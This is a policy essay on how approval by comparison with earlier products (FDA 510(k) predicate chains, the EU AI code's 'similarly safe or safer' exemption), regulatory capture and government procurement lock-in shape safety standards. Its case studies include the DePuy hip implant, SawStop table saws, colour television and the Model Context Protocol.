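In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, without a clinical study. Two months later, an Australian registry reported that an unusually high number of patients needed a second operation to repair or replace the implant. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales had found that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

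In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the ASR XL's predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 versions of the cup that fits into the pelvis. Many of these predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness. The finding of equivalence therefore meant only that the FDA considered the ASR XL no less safe and effective than its predicates, and did not establish how safe those were.

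The chain ended at three hips that surgeons had used before 1976. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes the article's finding that manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed revision surgery much more often than with other hips. The ASR XL also relied on what the researchers called a "split predicate". Its surface, metal-on-metal joint and large femoral head each resembled a feature of an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three.

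A company could use a recalled product as a predicate. According to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), a voluntarily recalled device remained eligible unless the FDA had ordered it off the market or a court had found that its maker had misbranded it. The head of the FDA's device centre said in 2012 that the law obliged his staff to accept such comparisons. Congress changed the law that year, and RAPS reported that the changes would let the FDA close some of these gaps, though less directly than safety campaigners wanted.

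The case is extreme because metal-on-metal hips were class III devices, which Congress had always intended to go through premarket approval, allowing 510(k) only as a temporary measure. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to schedule the end of that arrangement, but at the end of 2012, 19 types of class III device still used it. The FDA finally required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips in 2016, forty years after the original law. This persistence is much clearer than any in the retinal software rule.

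The comparisons let DePuy's design move a long way from anything regulators had tested, and each approval made the next comparison possible. This harm was almost the opposite of what happened to reactor fuel, because nobody forced DePuy to build an old design.

### How AI devices choose their predicates

AI tools have moved even faster along such chains of predicates. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), a study of clearances from 2019 to 2021, found that more than a third of the devices descended from a first-generation predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device in the chain to the next.

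Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced 98 AI tools that help radiologists find, diagnose or prioritise disease. One branch began with OsteoDetect, a tool for detecting bone fractures that was authorised through the De Novo pathway in 2018. Two breast-cancer tools, Transpara and PowerLook, used it as their predicate. Transpara then became the most common predicate for later breast tools in that branch. In another branch, an ultrasound tool for detecting coronary artery disease was cleared by comparison with an ultrasound tool for detecting breast lesions.

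The comparison itself proves little about the breast tools, because accuracy at finding a broken wrist is almost no evidence of accuracy at finding a tumour. The tools may still work well, since a company can submit data on its own product along with the comparison. Other branches were more consistent. All 67 tools for prioritising urgent scans descended from one De Novo product, Viz.AI, and Youssef and colleagues found no mismatch in what those tools did.

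In more recent data, the chains still appear to be growing quickly. Of the 168 AI devices in the study by Almarie and colleagues, 159 used 510(k) and nine used De Novo. The typical predicate was 2.2 years old. The devices with known predicates relied on 141 different ones, of which 137 had themselves been cleared by comparison through 510(k) and four had come through De Novo. Only 14 predicates served more than one of that year's devices, so no single early product was the standard for the whole field.

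There is little direct evidence of how these devices affect patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that only six of 691 devices cleared up to 2023 had summaries reporting a randomised trial. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that three of 1,059 radiology devices had registered prospective trials. The trial behind IDx-DR was therefore unusually strong for an AI device. However, the 2023 study of predicates found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI, so nobody has shown harm on the scale of the hip implants.

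To make the comparisons more reliable, the FDA published draft guidance in September 2023 advising companies to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. It also lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to an algorithm so that the FDA can approve them in advance. This extends an idea in IDx-DR's change protocol. Almarie and colleagues found such plans in 28 of the 168 summaries from 2024.

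### "Similarly safe or safer" models in Europe

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a form of approval by comparison. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, normally requires signatories to have independent experts evaluate each model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lets them skip this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already shown to comply, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also don't have to publish summaries of their safety work for a similarly safe or safer model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

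Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, call the earlier model a "safe reference model". A developer makes the comparison separately for each major risk, such as cyberattacks, and has to meet three conditions:

1. It can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
2. On relevant benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
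3. It knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

The developer must also know the reference model well enough to judge all this, so the reference is usually one of its own models, or perhaps an open-weight model that it can examine. Under 510(k), by contrast, Eyenuk could rely on a rival's device. A company with an assessed model can therefore save work on its next one, but a newcomer may have nothing to compare with if its competitors all keep their weights closed.

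The third condition makes the exemption easier to claim for a model built like the old one, though it doesn't forbid a new architecture. A developer with a safer but unfamiliar design might have to go through the full evaluation to prove that it is safer. That seems reasonable, because outside experts are most likely to find something unexpected in an unfamiliar design.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the exemption as a "pretty broad ranging clause" that helps keep the code focused on the frontier. Without it, evaluators would spend time on minor updates and weaker models. The code also addresses the problem of the recalled hip. If a reference model loses its status, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

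The idea has begun to spread into companies' own policies. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for developers' safety frameworks. Anyone may copy the template, which includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models".

### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Some companies also compare their safeguards with those of competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

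The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a similar provision. If another company reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might reduce its own safeguards, because its model would then add little risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

These clauses have a reasonable basis, since strict safeguards on one model will prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from another. But an attacker may not have access to the rival model, or may find it harder to use, and two unsafe models can reach more people than one. The clauses also let the least careful developer affect the standard for everyone else. A medical device company has to show that its product is as safe as an approved one, but these clauses allow comparison with a product that nobody has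 approved.

### Five models, each slightly riskier than the last

Suppose a developer releases five models, and outside experts fully evaluate only Model 1. A later model counts as similarly safe if it is no more than 10% worse than its predecessor on each of two measures. The first is how many of every 1,000 dangerous requests get past the model's safeguards. The second is the share of the requests that get past for which the model gives help that works. Multiplying the two gives the number of successful attacks per 1,000 dangerous requests.

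| Model | Requests that get through, per 1,000 | Share that produce working help | Successful attacks per 1,000 | Increase since Model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 30.0% | 3.0 | – |
| 2 | 11.0 | 33.0% | 3.6 | 21% |
| 3 | 12.1 | 36.3% | 4.4 | 46% |
| 4 | 13.3 | 39.9% | 5.3 | 77% |
| 5 | 14.6 | 43.9% | 6.4 | 114% |

Every model passes, yet Model 5 is more than twice as dangerous as the one the experts examined. If officials had considered anything above five successful attacks per 1,000 unacceptable, Model 4 should have failed, but nobody compared it with that limit. In general, if each comparison allows each of *k* measures to worsen by a proportion *d*, the risk after *n* comparisons can reach (1 + *d*)^(*kn*) times the original. Here that is 1.1⁸, or about 2.14 times.

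This can happen even if the developer is honest. If it tested Models 1 and 2 with 10,000 dangerous requests each, about 100 would get past the first model's safeguards and 110 past the second's. Chance typically moves each count by about ten, so a careful tester could easily conclude that the models were equal. Some differences would favor the newer model, and better safeguards could reverse the trend. But developers are trying to make their models more capable, so errors and allowances in comparing capability will tend to add up in one direction.

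Comparing every model with Model 1 would stop the drift early. Model 3 would fail, because 12.1 requests get through and the limit would be 11.0. The European code may have a similar effect, because a model released since the code appeared can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full risk assessment and mitigation process. This suggests that if Model 2 had skipped the outside evaluation, it could not be the reference for Model 3. A developer might reply that Model 2 followed the code, which permits the exemption. The code also calls for a safety margin to account for uncertainty, but reapplying the margin at each step slows the drift and might not end it.

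The company clauses have no equivalent of Model 1. If one developer weakens its safeguards to just above a careless rival's, a third developer can cite both, and the next comparison starts from the lower level. OpenAI's condition about the overall risk of severe harm could prevent this, but only if the company uses the risk before the first rival's release as its baseline, rather than the risk on the day of its own decision.

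## How suppliers influence the yardstick

A developer that claims its new model is as safe as its old one usually supplies most of the evidence. The maker of a new product usually does so too when officials calibrate a rule on that product, because it knows the most about the product and has the most to gain from the result. The maker can keep the rule close to its product by controlling the information officials rely on, by lobbying, or by getting the rest of the industry to adopt its technical standard.

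### What only the supplier knows

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulators are especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. A supplier can benefit from these conditions without misleading anyone. Even if it answers every question honestly with data from its own product, officials will learn a lot about that product and very little about the alternatives.

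Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, checked whether companies dominate the evidence that reaches American officials through public comments. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources cited in the 2,664 most substantial. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil-society organisations cited more research and more law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let an industry control a regulator's information.

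That is reassuring about public comments, but citations are a poor measure of the information that matters most for calibration. A company can report an unpublished test result without citing anything, and it may be the only one able to supply that result. Companies also talk to officials in private, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did when they reviewed the draft federal testing framework.

In the European Union, companies also help put the rules into practice. Those that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI write their own safety frameworks, define which systemic risks are acceptable and report on their own models, while the EU's AI Office supervises. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, call the large technology companies "co-stewards" of regulation. They compared the code with the AI Act and with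 ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines warned against treating ethics as box-ticking, but Oleart and Flores Moleón read the code as making trust depend on whether a company has documented its model properly.

The researchers closely read three documents. This method can show how the texts divide responsibility, but not which company obtained which clause or whether a different process would have produced safer models. According to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, the Commission says independent experts prepared the code with nearly 1,000 stakeholders. The researchers' account and the Commission's could both be right, since many people can comment on a code that still depends on a few companies' tests. Each signatory sets its own criteria, so the code doesn't force one firm's threshold on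 the others, but a newcomer without criteria will probably start from those the leading companies have published.

### Callander's race between officials and industry

The political economist Steven Callander has described how lobbying could fix an entire industry's technology. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Officials can learn most of a new technology's effects only by watching people use it, so they let the industry grow.
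2. As the industry grows, it gains money, employees who vote and perhaps public sympathy. By the time officials know which rules they want, it may be strong enough to stop them.
3. The companies that entered the market first also entered politics first, so they have more influence than later arrivals.
4. If a newcomer threatens to overtake them with a different technology, they can lobby for standards that favour their own.
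5. Newcomers foresee this and stay close to the leaders' approach, so that nobody can use a standard against them.
6. The industry keeps whatever approach it happened to try first and leaves the others unexplored.

The fifth step means the leaders may never have to obtain a standard. Suppose a newcomer could earn $100 million from a new design if the law allows it, or $60 million from an imitation of the leader's product. If *p* is the chance that the leaders win a standard that shuts out the new design, the design's expected value is (1 − *p*) × $100 million. The newcomer will imitate the leader whenever *p* is above 40%. The leaders then have no reason to lobby against a design that nobody is building, and researchers looking for evidence of their influence will find none.

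Callander's chapter sketches an argument without a formal model or data on AI companies. Its one example of political power is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. This example shows how quickly a new industry can gain influence, but it doesn't show that newcomers copied the leaders' technology out of fear.

The argument also works less well if the newcomers are powerful. Google and Meta already employed lobbyists long before they released chatbots, and Nvidia, which took part in the August meetings about open-source models, is a large, established company. A small company with an unusual safety design is in a much weaker position, so Callander's fifth step applies better to it.

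### Stigler and the cost of competing

The best-known theory of capture dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*). Stigler treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. A small group of companies with a lot at stake will organise and pay for a favourable rule, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. One of the most valuable things an industry can get this way is a barrier to new competitors.

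In Stigler's account, existing companies mainly want to keep others out. Callander adds that they may also determine what newcomers build. Neither idea fully explains why a company would ask for a rule that costs it money. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in 1983 that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs by more.

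Suppose a safety programme costs any AI developer $20 million a year. That is $2 per customer for a market leader with 10 million customers and $40 for a newcomer with 500,000. If the newcomer has to raise its price by $40 to cover the cost, the leader can do the same without losing its price advantage and keep $38 of the increase. A rule based on the leader's product widens the gap, because the leader has already paid for most of what the rule requires.

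This theory predicts that leading companies will sometimes support strict regulation. A company that believed its product was dangerous would do the same, so a company's support for a rule is weak evidence of its motives.

### Standards wars

A supplier can also make its product the yardstick through the market, if enough other companies adopt its technology before officials choose a standard. In *The Art of Standards Wars*, the economists Shapiro and Varian call battles for market dominance between incompatible technologies "standards wars". According to *Waging a Standards War*, a chapter of their book *Information Rules*, some end with a single winner, while others end in a truce, as with modems, or leave two survivors, as with video-game consoles.

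Four things do much to decide which technology wins. One is the installed base, meaning the users, equipment and trained staff already committed to a technology. Expectations matter because few people want to buy something they think will soon be obsolete, so a technology can win partly because everyone believes it will. Allies matter because most technologies need other products to be useful, as a television needs programmes. The fourth is whether a company makes its new technology compatible with what people already own. Compatibility lets them switch cheaply, but the design then has to accommodate the old equipment.

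Official approval can change all four. It gives a technology credibility, attracts allies and may require people to buy it. But it doesn't guarantee that they will, as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting regulator, found in the 1950s.

### The colour television standard that lasted three years

After the Second World War, the broadcaster CBS developed a colour system that spun a disc of red, blue and green segments in front of the picture tube. RCA, which made television sets and owned the rival network NBC, was working on a system without moving parts. The FCC thought it had to choose one. Dishman (2013), in *The Following Program*, explains that the available frequencies had room for only one system, and that a transmitter and a receiver had to use the same one.

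The FCC compared the systems in field tests in 1949 and 1950. It found that CBS had the best picture and simple equipment, while RCA's colours were inaccurate and its receivers bulky and complicated. It adopted the CBS system in October 1950, a reasonable decision given the products it had tested.

Existing television sets could not show CBS's colour broadcasts, even in black and white, without an adapter. Time's *Color Enigma* reported that Americans had 7 million sets, and that an adapter would cost about $25 and a colour converter another $50. Adapting every set would have cost about $175 million, and adding converters as well would have brought the total to about $525 million. The FCC replied that it should not deprive 40 million families of colour television to spare the owners of 7 million sets.

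The FCC's plan depended on the manufacturers. According to the Early Television Museum, the FCC reasoned that Americans were buying 5 to 6 million sets a year, so if new sets could receive both kinds of signal, about 40% of all sets would work with CBS broadcasts within a year. The manufacturers refused to build such sets. CBS had no factories of its own and said it had no plans to make sets.

RCA sued, and a court in Chicago suspended the FCC's decision for CBS until the Supreme Court upheld it in May 1951. CBS began regular colour broadcasts in New York on 25 June and stopped on 19 October, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Color Television*. That month the government banned the manufacture of colour sets because of the Korean War. Meanwhile, an industry committee, the National Television System Committee (NTSC), was modifying RCA's system, which let existing sets show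 colour broadcasts in black and white. On 17 December 1953 the FCC replaced the CBS standard with the NTSC's.

The CBS standard had official approval but almost no adopters, so in Arthur's model the FCC could abandon it easily. The wartime ban makes the lesson less clear, because CBS might have found more viewers without the ban. Still, the case shows that a regulator can reverse its first choice if few people have invested in it and a powerful rival has a better alternative.

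RCA's success also depended on the earlier black-and-white standard, which the NTSC had played a key role in setting and which the new colour signal had to fit. The 1953 colour standard lasted until the digital switchover of 2009. Farrell and Shapiro (1992), in *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television*, judged it technically worse than PAL and SECAM, the European colour standards that came about 15 years later. For high-definition television, the FCC again required new signals to fit the existing broadcast channels, which Farrell and Shapiro thought might reduce picture quality, raise costs and waste scarce frequencies. Although the regulator's choice of CBS was easy to undo, the need to accommodate equipment that people already owned constrained television design for decades.

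### SawStop and the 3.5-millimetre cut

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat surface. According to *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, Stephen Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, began to wonder in 1999 whether a saw could stop its blade fast enough to save a finger. His company, SawStop, developed a system that puts an electrical signal on the blade, detects contact with skin and jams a brake into the blade within milliseconds.

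Gass and colleagues asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to make this kind of protection compulsory in April 2003, the year before saws with it went on sale. CPSC's *Revised Final Table Saws Market Research Report* says they requested a system that retracts the blade instantly when it touches flesh, which closely matched their own product.

The regulator eventually proposed a broader rule. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) would have allowed any system that limited the cut to 3.5 mm when a test probe, standing in for a finger, moved into the spinning blade at one metre per second. The limit was based on a finding by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private body that writes safety standards, that cuts up to 4 mm deep usually heal without complications, while deeper ones need more serious treatment. Staff subtracted 0.5 mm for the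 outer layer of skin because the probe represented the flesh beneath it.

In 11 tests each, a SawStop saw cut the probe by 1.5 to 2.8 mm and a rival saw from Bosch cut it by 1.8 to 2.5 mm. If officials had set the limit at SawStop's worst result, it would have been 2.8 mm.

Other parts of the proposal relied more heavily on SawStop. Staff measured how the cut varied with speed on one SawStop model, found a linear relationship and concluded that testing at a single speed was enough. A system that detects a hand before it reaches the blade might not show the same relationship. Gass was also the source for the estimate that hands rarely approach a blade faster than 0.368 metres per second, and SawStop supplied records of more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury. Those records helped support the assumption that the technology would prevent 90% of the cost of blade injuries. Only SawStop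 could have supplied so many records of real accidents, and it had an obvious interest in what they showed.

### One patent out of more than a hundred

In principle, any manufacturer could meet the limit in its own way. Bosch used an explosive charge to drop the blade below the table, and the Austrian company Felder used electromagnets. In January 2017, however, the US International Trade Commission barred imports of Bosch's saw because it infringed two SawStop patents. The CPSC proposed its first version of the rule four months later. By 2023, Felder offered its system in only one line of saws, which cost more than $25,000.

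The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, which presents the position of SawStop's competitors, argues that the proposal was in effect a design standard if nobody could avoid SawStop's patents. The CPSC replied that rival systems already existed and that a three-year delay before the rule took effect would encourage more. But Bosch was not selling a saw with such a system in the United States at the time, and Felder's was far too expensive for most buyers, which weakened the reply.

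SawStop tried to use access to its patents to get a competitor to lobby for a CPSC rule. The competitor, Grizzly, asked for a licence in 2011. In a letter quoted by ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, Gass replied that SawStop would earn less from royalties than from selling the saws itself, but that this would change if the CPSC required the technology. He said that if Grizzly was serious, it should encourage the commission to act as soon as possible.

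In February 2024, SawStop promised to give the public one patent, which it said opponents had called their main obstacle, on the day a rule took effect (SawStop, 2024). Feldman and Dziak (2024) pointed out that SawStop owned more than 100 patents. SawStop's chief executive had told the commission, "We are not a gatekeeper." In May, SawStop sued Felder over three other patents.

The proposal also fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. The trade group puts the typical price of a bench saw, the smallest and cheapest kind, at about $250, while SawStop's cheapest saw cost $900. The CPSC expected the rule to add $285 to $700 to the price of bench saws that lacked the technology.

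| | Typical rival | SawStop's cheapest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | $250 | $900 | $650 |
| With the rule, lowest increase | $535 | $900 | $365 |
| With the rule, highest increase | $950 | $900 | −$50 |

SawStop already fitted the system to every saw it made, so it could have gained customers without changing anything.

The rule may still have been a good idea. The CPSC estimated that it would prevent or reduce 49,176 injuries and produce net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. A review cited by the trade group found a net loss of $388 million a year. The SBA Office of Advocacy said in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) that the commission's analysis of the effect on small businesses was still deficient.

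SawStop's opponents also lobbied, leading resistance to similar bills in California and Illinois, which stalled, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*. Two members of Congress introduced a bill to delay the federal rule until five years after SawStop's patents expired or became open to other manufacturers. In August 2025 the CPSC, by then led by acting chairman Feldman, announced that it would drop the proposal. CPSC (2025) quoted Feldman's objection to rules that "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". A German company had owned SawStop since 2017. The CPSC formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September, more than 22 years after the petition.

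Callander assumes that the first company with a technology is also the most politically powerful. SawStop had the technology first, but its opponents already dominated the market for ordinary saws and had much more to lose. Their victory prevented a possible monopoly but also left the injury problem unsolved. American emergency departments treated about 30,000 table-saw blade injuries in 2021, almost exactly as many as in 2010.

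### The Model Context Protocol

AI also has a standards contest over how models connect to other software. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open set of rules for these connections. The owner of a database or calendar writes one program, called a server, that lists what a model may read or do there. Any AI application that follows the protocol can then use the server.

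A shared protocol appeals to developers because it saves work. If 10 applications each need a separate connector for each of 50 tools, developers have to build 500 connectors. With a shared protocol, they adapt each application and each tool once, for a total of 60 adaptations. Every new server also makes the protocol more useful to the next application, as in Arthur's model.

Anthropic soon gained the allies that CBS had lacked. OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, and Google DeepMind followed in April. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Unlike SawStop, which had offered to give up one patent if the government required its kind of product, Anthropic let its competitors use MCP from the start, and they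 adopted it without a government order.

MCP is widely used in industry, but it isn't an official standard. An agency might list it as one acceptable way to connect a model to tools, which would leave other designs open. Or it might require developers to record every action an AI agent takes as an MCP request. That would suit agents that use tools through MCP servers, but not one that operates a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse, because many of its actions would never pass through a server. A rule that required a complete record of actions, in any reliable format, would serve the same purpose without assuming that agents use Anthropic's design.

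The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is good evidence that a first supplier can set an industry standard, but it does not show that one has set a government's yardstick. A better test will be whether official rules that refer to MCP also accept equivalent protocols.

### Telling help from capture

Officials still need suppliers' help. Only SawStop had 7,000 records of fingers touching its blades, and no outsider knows a frontier model as well as its developer does. Officials who refused this help would often have to guess.

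In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue for governing AI through voluntary standards that companies and other interested groups agree on in an open process. They call this a "second-best" approach because ideal governance is out of reach. An open process would let rivals challenge a leader's assumptions, but it can also protect older products. In 2015 and 2016, UL held votes on adding a depth-of-cut limit to its voluntary table saw standards. Both proposals failed, despite support from the CPSC's staff.

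Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, warn that relying too much on industry for technical standards leaves decisions about values to people whom voters can't hold to account. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so the warning comes from inside the industry. SawStop's engineers could say how deeply a blade would cut, but they had no special authority to decide whether preventing the injury was worth doubling the price of a cheap saw. Likewise, being able to measure how often a jailbreak works doesn't make an AI developer the right party to decide how much risk the public should accept.

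Competition between lobbyists helps because each company has a reason to expose weak points in the others' evidence. For example, Bosch and the power-tool trade group got the CPSC to correct an ambiguous description of its test. But rivals don't always supply the missing information. Callander describes earlier work with a colleague, Li, that found officials have more difficulty learning about a technology's harms from companies as market competition increases. Competitors with similar products may also overlook the same problems.

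Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof requires evidence of intent and effect. The following records would help to provide it.

| Record | Suggests useful help | Suggests capture |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts from before and after the supplier's comments | Changes follow from evidence about risk | Changes favour the supplier without a safety reason |
| Tests by outsiders | They reproduce the supplier's results | They contradict the results, but officials keep the requirement |
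| Results for other designs | Designs that are equally safe can pass | Designs that are equally safe fail |
| Patents and licences | The supplier discloses them and offers fair terms | The supplier conceals them or gains control over who can comply |
| The supplier's own messages | They discuss how to reduce harm | They discuss how to keep competitors out |

SawStop offered regulators useful evidence while also seeking a commercial advantage. Tests by the CPSC's own staff supported the company's claims, and the limit came from an injury threshold. But the letter to Grizzly and the lawsuits show that SawStop also saw the rule as something it could use against competitors.

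Outsiders don't have the drafts of the federal AI testing framework or the companies' comments on them. Publishing both, with dangerous technical details removed, would show whether officials changed the text to suit a particular product. The jailbreak severity scale is easier to check, because researchers can apply it to models with different kinds of protection and see whether equally dangerous jailbreaks get the same score.

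Even complete records would not show the kind of influence Callander describes, in which newcomers abandon an unusual design before anyone lobbies against it. To find it, researchers would have to ask developers and investors which designs they gave up and why, then compare the answers across countries where the leading companies differ in political power.

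## How a public purchase becomes a standard

A government can also make one supplier's product the standard by buying it. A department chooses the product, builds its work around it, and then describes its needs in terms of what it already has. Sometimes the supplier arranges this, for instance by drafting the specification for officials who don't know enough to write their own. Shaping a public purchase to favour one supplier is called procurement capture. Officials who are happy with a product may also write the next contract around it without prompting.

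### From first purchase to renewal

A purchase usually begins with market research, in which officials find out what they could buy. If only one company makes a new kind of product, they will probably learn to describe their needs from that company's demonstrations. American federal buyers now have more freedom in this research. In *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53*, Bradley (2025) told Commerce Department buyers that the main federal purchasing rulebook no longer lists techniques they must use. Buyers might hold a panel with experts from several companies, or they might stop after one call if they are in a hurry.

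The officials then write the specification. They may name a brand, or describe one product so closely that no other fits. Suppose an agency that has been using Claude asks for an assistant that the developer hosts and that screens every input with a separate classifier. No vendor's name appears in the specification, but a company whose model runs on the agency's own computers can't bid.

Security authorisation also favours the first supplier. The budget-office memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), requires an AI system that runs as an agency information system to have authorisation before use. The first supplier gets its authorisation during the first contract. If the next tender requires bidders to have one already, the first supplier may be the only company that qualifies. The agency could instead require authorisation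 by the day the service starts, which would protect it equally well and let other companies compete.

Once the product is in use, the agency connects it to other systems and trains its staff on it. In their study of defence purchases of AI, Larson, Lueck and Soltys (2026) attribute lock-in to proprietary architectures, data formats and integration dependencies that make it harder for a government to change supplier. Staff habits add to the lock-in, because instructions that employees have refined for one model may work less well with another.

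At renewal, the agency may be able to skip competition. American rules allow this where there is "only one responsible source" and no other product will satisfy the agency's requirements, according to a comparison of the old and new rules from Schwabe (2025). For some follow-on contracts, the agency can also argue that a new supplier would mean duplicating costs that it couldn't expect to recover through competition, so the expense of the first purchase becomes a legal reason for the second.

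Officials may soon need less approval for sole-source awards. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, an alert from the law firm Wiley (2026), describes a proposed rule that would let contracting officers at the Pentagon, NASA and the Coast Guard approve such awards of up to $10 million each. The limit at other agencies would be $900,000.

### A cheaper bid that loses

Suppose an agency with 2,000 caseworkers has used AI assistant A for several years and invites bids for the next three years. A's maker charges $4 million a year. A newer company offers assistant B, which works equally well, for $3.2 million. The agency adds switching costs to B's bid.

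| Cost over three years | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | $12.0m | $9.6m |
| New security accreditation | – | $0.9m |
| Rebuilding connections to 12 other systems | – | $1.2m |
| Six hours of training per caseworker, at $50 an hour | – | $0.6m |
| Keeping A running for three months during the change | – | $1.0m |
| **Total** | **$12.0m** | **$13.3m** |

B is 20% cheaper but loses by $1.3 million because switching to it would cost $3.7 million. The agency is right to count that cost, since it would have to pay it. But B saves only $0.8 million a year, so the agency would need more than four and a half years to recover the cost, and each contract lasts three. If nothing changes, B will lose every tender for the same reason, even though switching at the start would save the agency $3.5 million over three contracts.

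A's maker can also take advantage of the situation. It could raise its price by 10%, to $4.4 million a year, and still win.

The result depends partly on the agency's first contract with A. If that contract had required standard connections and documents that a successor could reuse, the accreditation and rebuilding might have cost $0.7 million instead of $2.1 million. B's total would then be $11.9 million, and A's maker would have to cut its price to keep the contract. The agency could also have asked all the original bidders what leaving their product would cost and added that figure to their bids. No bidder was the incumbent yet, so they would all have been under pressure to keep that cost low.

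### Rules against naming a brand

In the European Union, Article 42 of Directive 2014/24 generally forbids technical specifications that name a make, trade mark, patent or particular process if this would favour or exclude certain companies or products. A buyer may name one if the subject of the contract justifies it or, exceptionally, if it can't describe its needs precisely enough in another way. In the second case, it must add the words "or equivalent".

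The EU's Court of Justice applied the article to materials in January 2025. Fluvius, a Belgian network operator, had specified stoneware and concrete drainage pipes, which shut out DYKA, a maker of plastic pipes. The court held that a buyer can't require a particular material without adding "or equivalent" unless the subject of the contract makes that material inevitable. A developer that protects its model differently might use similar reasoning to challenge a tender that required a safeguard classifier.

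European law also limits renewals without competition. Article 32 of the directive allows a direct award if only one company can do the work for technical reasons, but not if the buyer caused this by artificially narrowing its requirements.

American rules have become less detailed. *Use of brand name or equal purchase descriptions*, the text still in the federal rulebook in March 2026, gives preference to performance specifications but lets a buyer ask for a named product "or equal" if the buyer describes the features an equal product must have. In June 2025, *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 11* (Koses, 2025) switched buyers at the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to a shorter text without these requirements. It also removed the standard clause on "brand name or equal" purchases from new contracts.

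Agencies are using such texts while the government formally rewrites the rulebook. Under the official guidance in *FAR Overhaul*, buyers may keep following practices that the overhaul removed unless the new rules prohibit them. A buyer can therefore still list the features a product needs to count as "equal" to the named one. But the rulebook no longer guarantees that list, so rival products have less protection when a buyer is careless.

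The overhaul kept the legal requirements that protect competition in general, and defence buyers have had a stricter rule. *Selecting and Developing Requirements Documents*, part of the Pentagon's supplement to the rulebook, requires a written justification and approval for "brand name or equal" descriptions in the department's main purchasing procedures.

### How often tenders favour one supplier

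In several counts from about 2008 to 2013, OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology, searched European buyers' public notices of software contracts for trade marks such as Microsoft and Oracle. Roughly a tenth to a quarter of the notices named one, depending on the period. The method is easy to repeat, but it counts some lawful uses, such as a purchase of extra licences for existing software. It also misses specifications that describe one product without naming it, and brand names that appear only in the longer tender documents.

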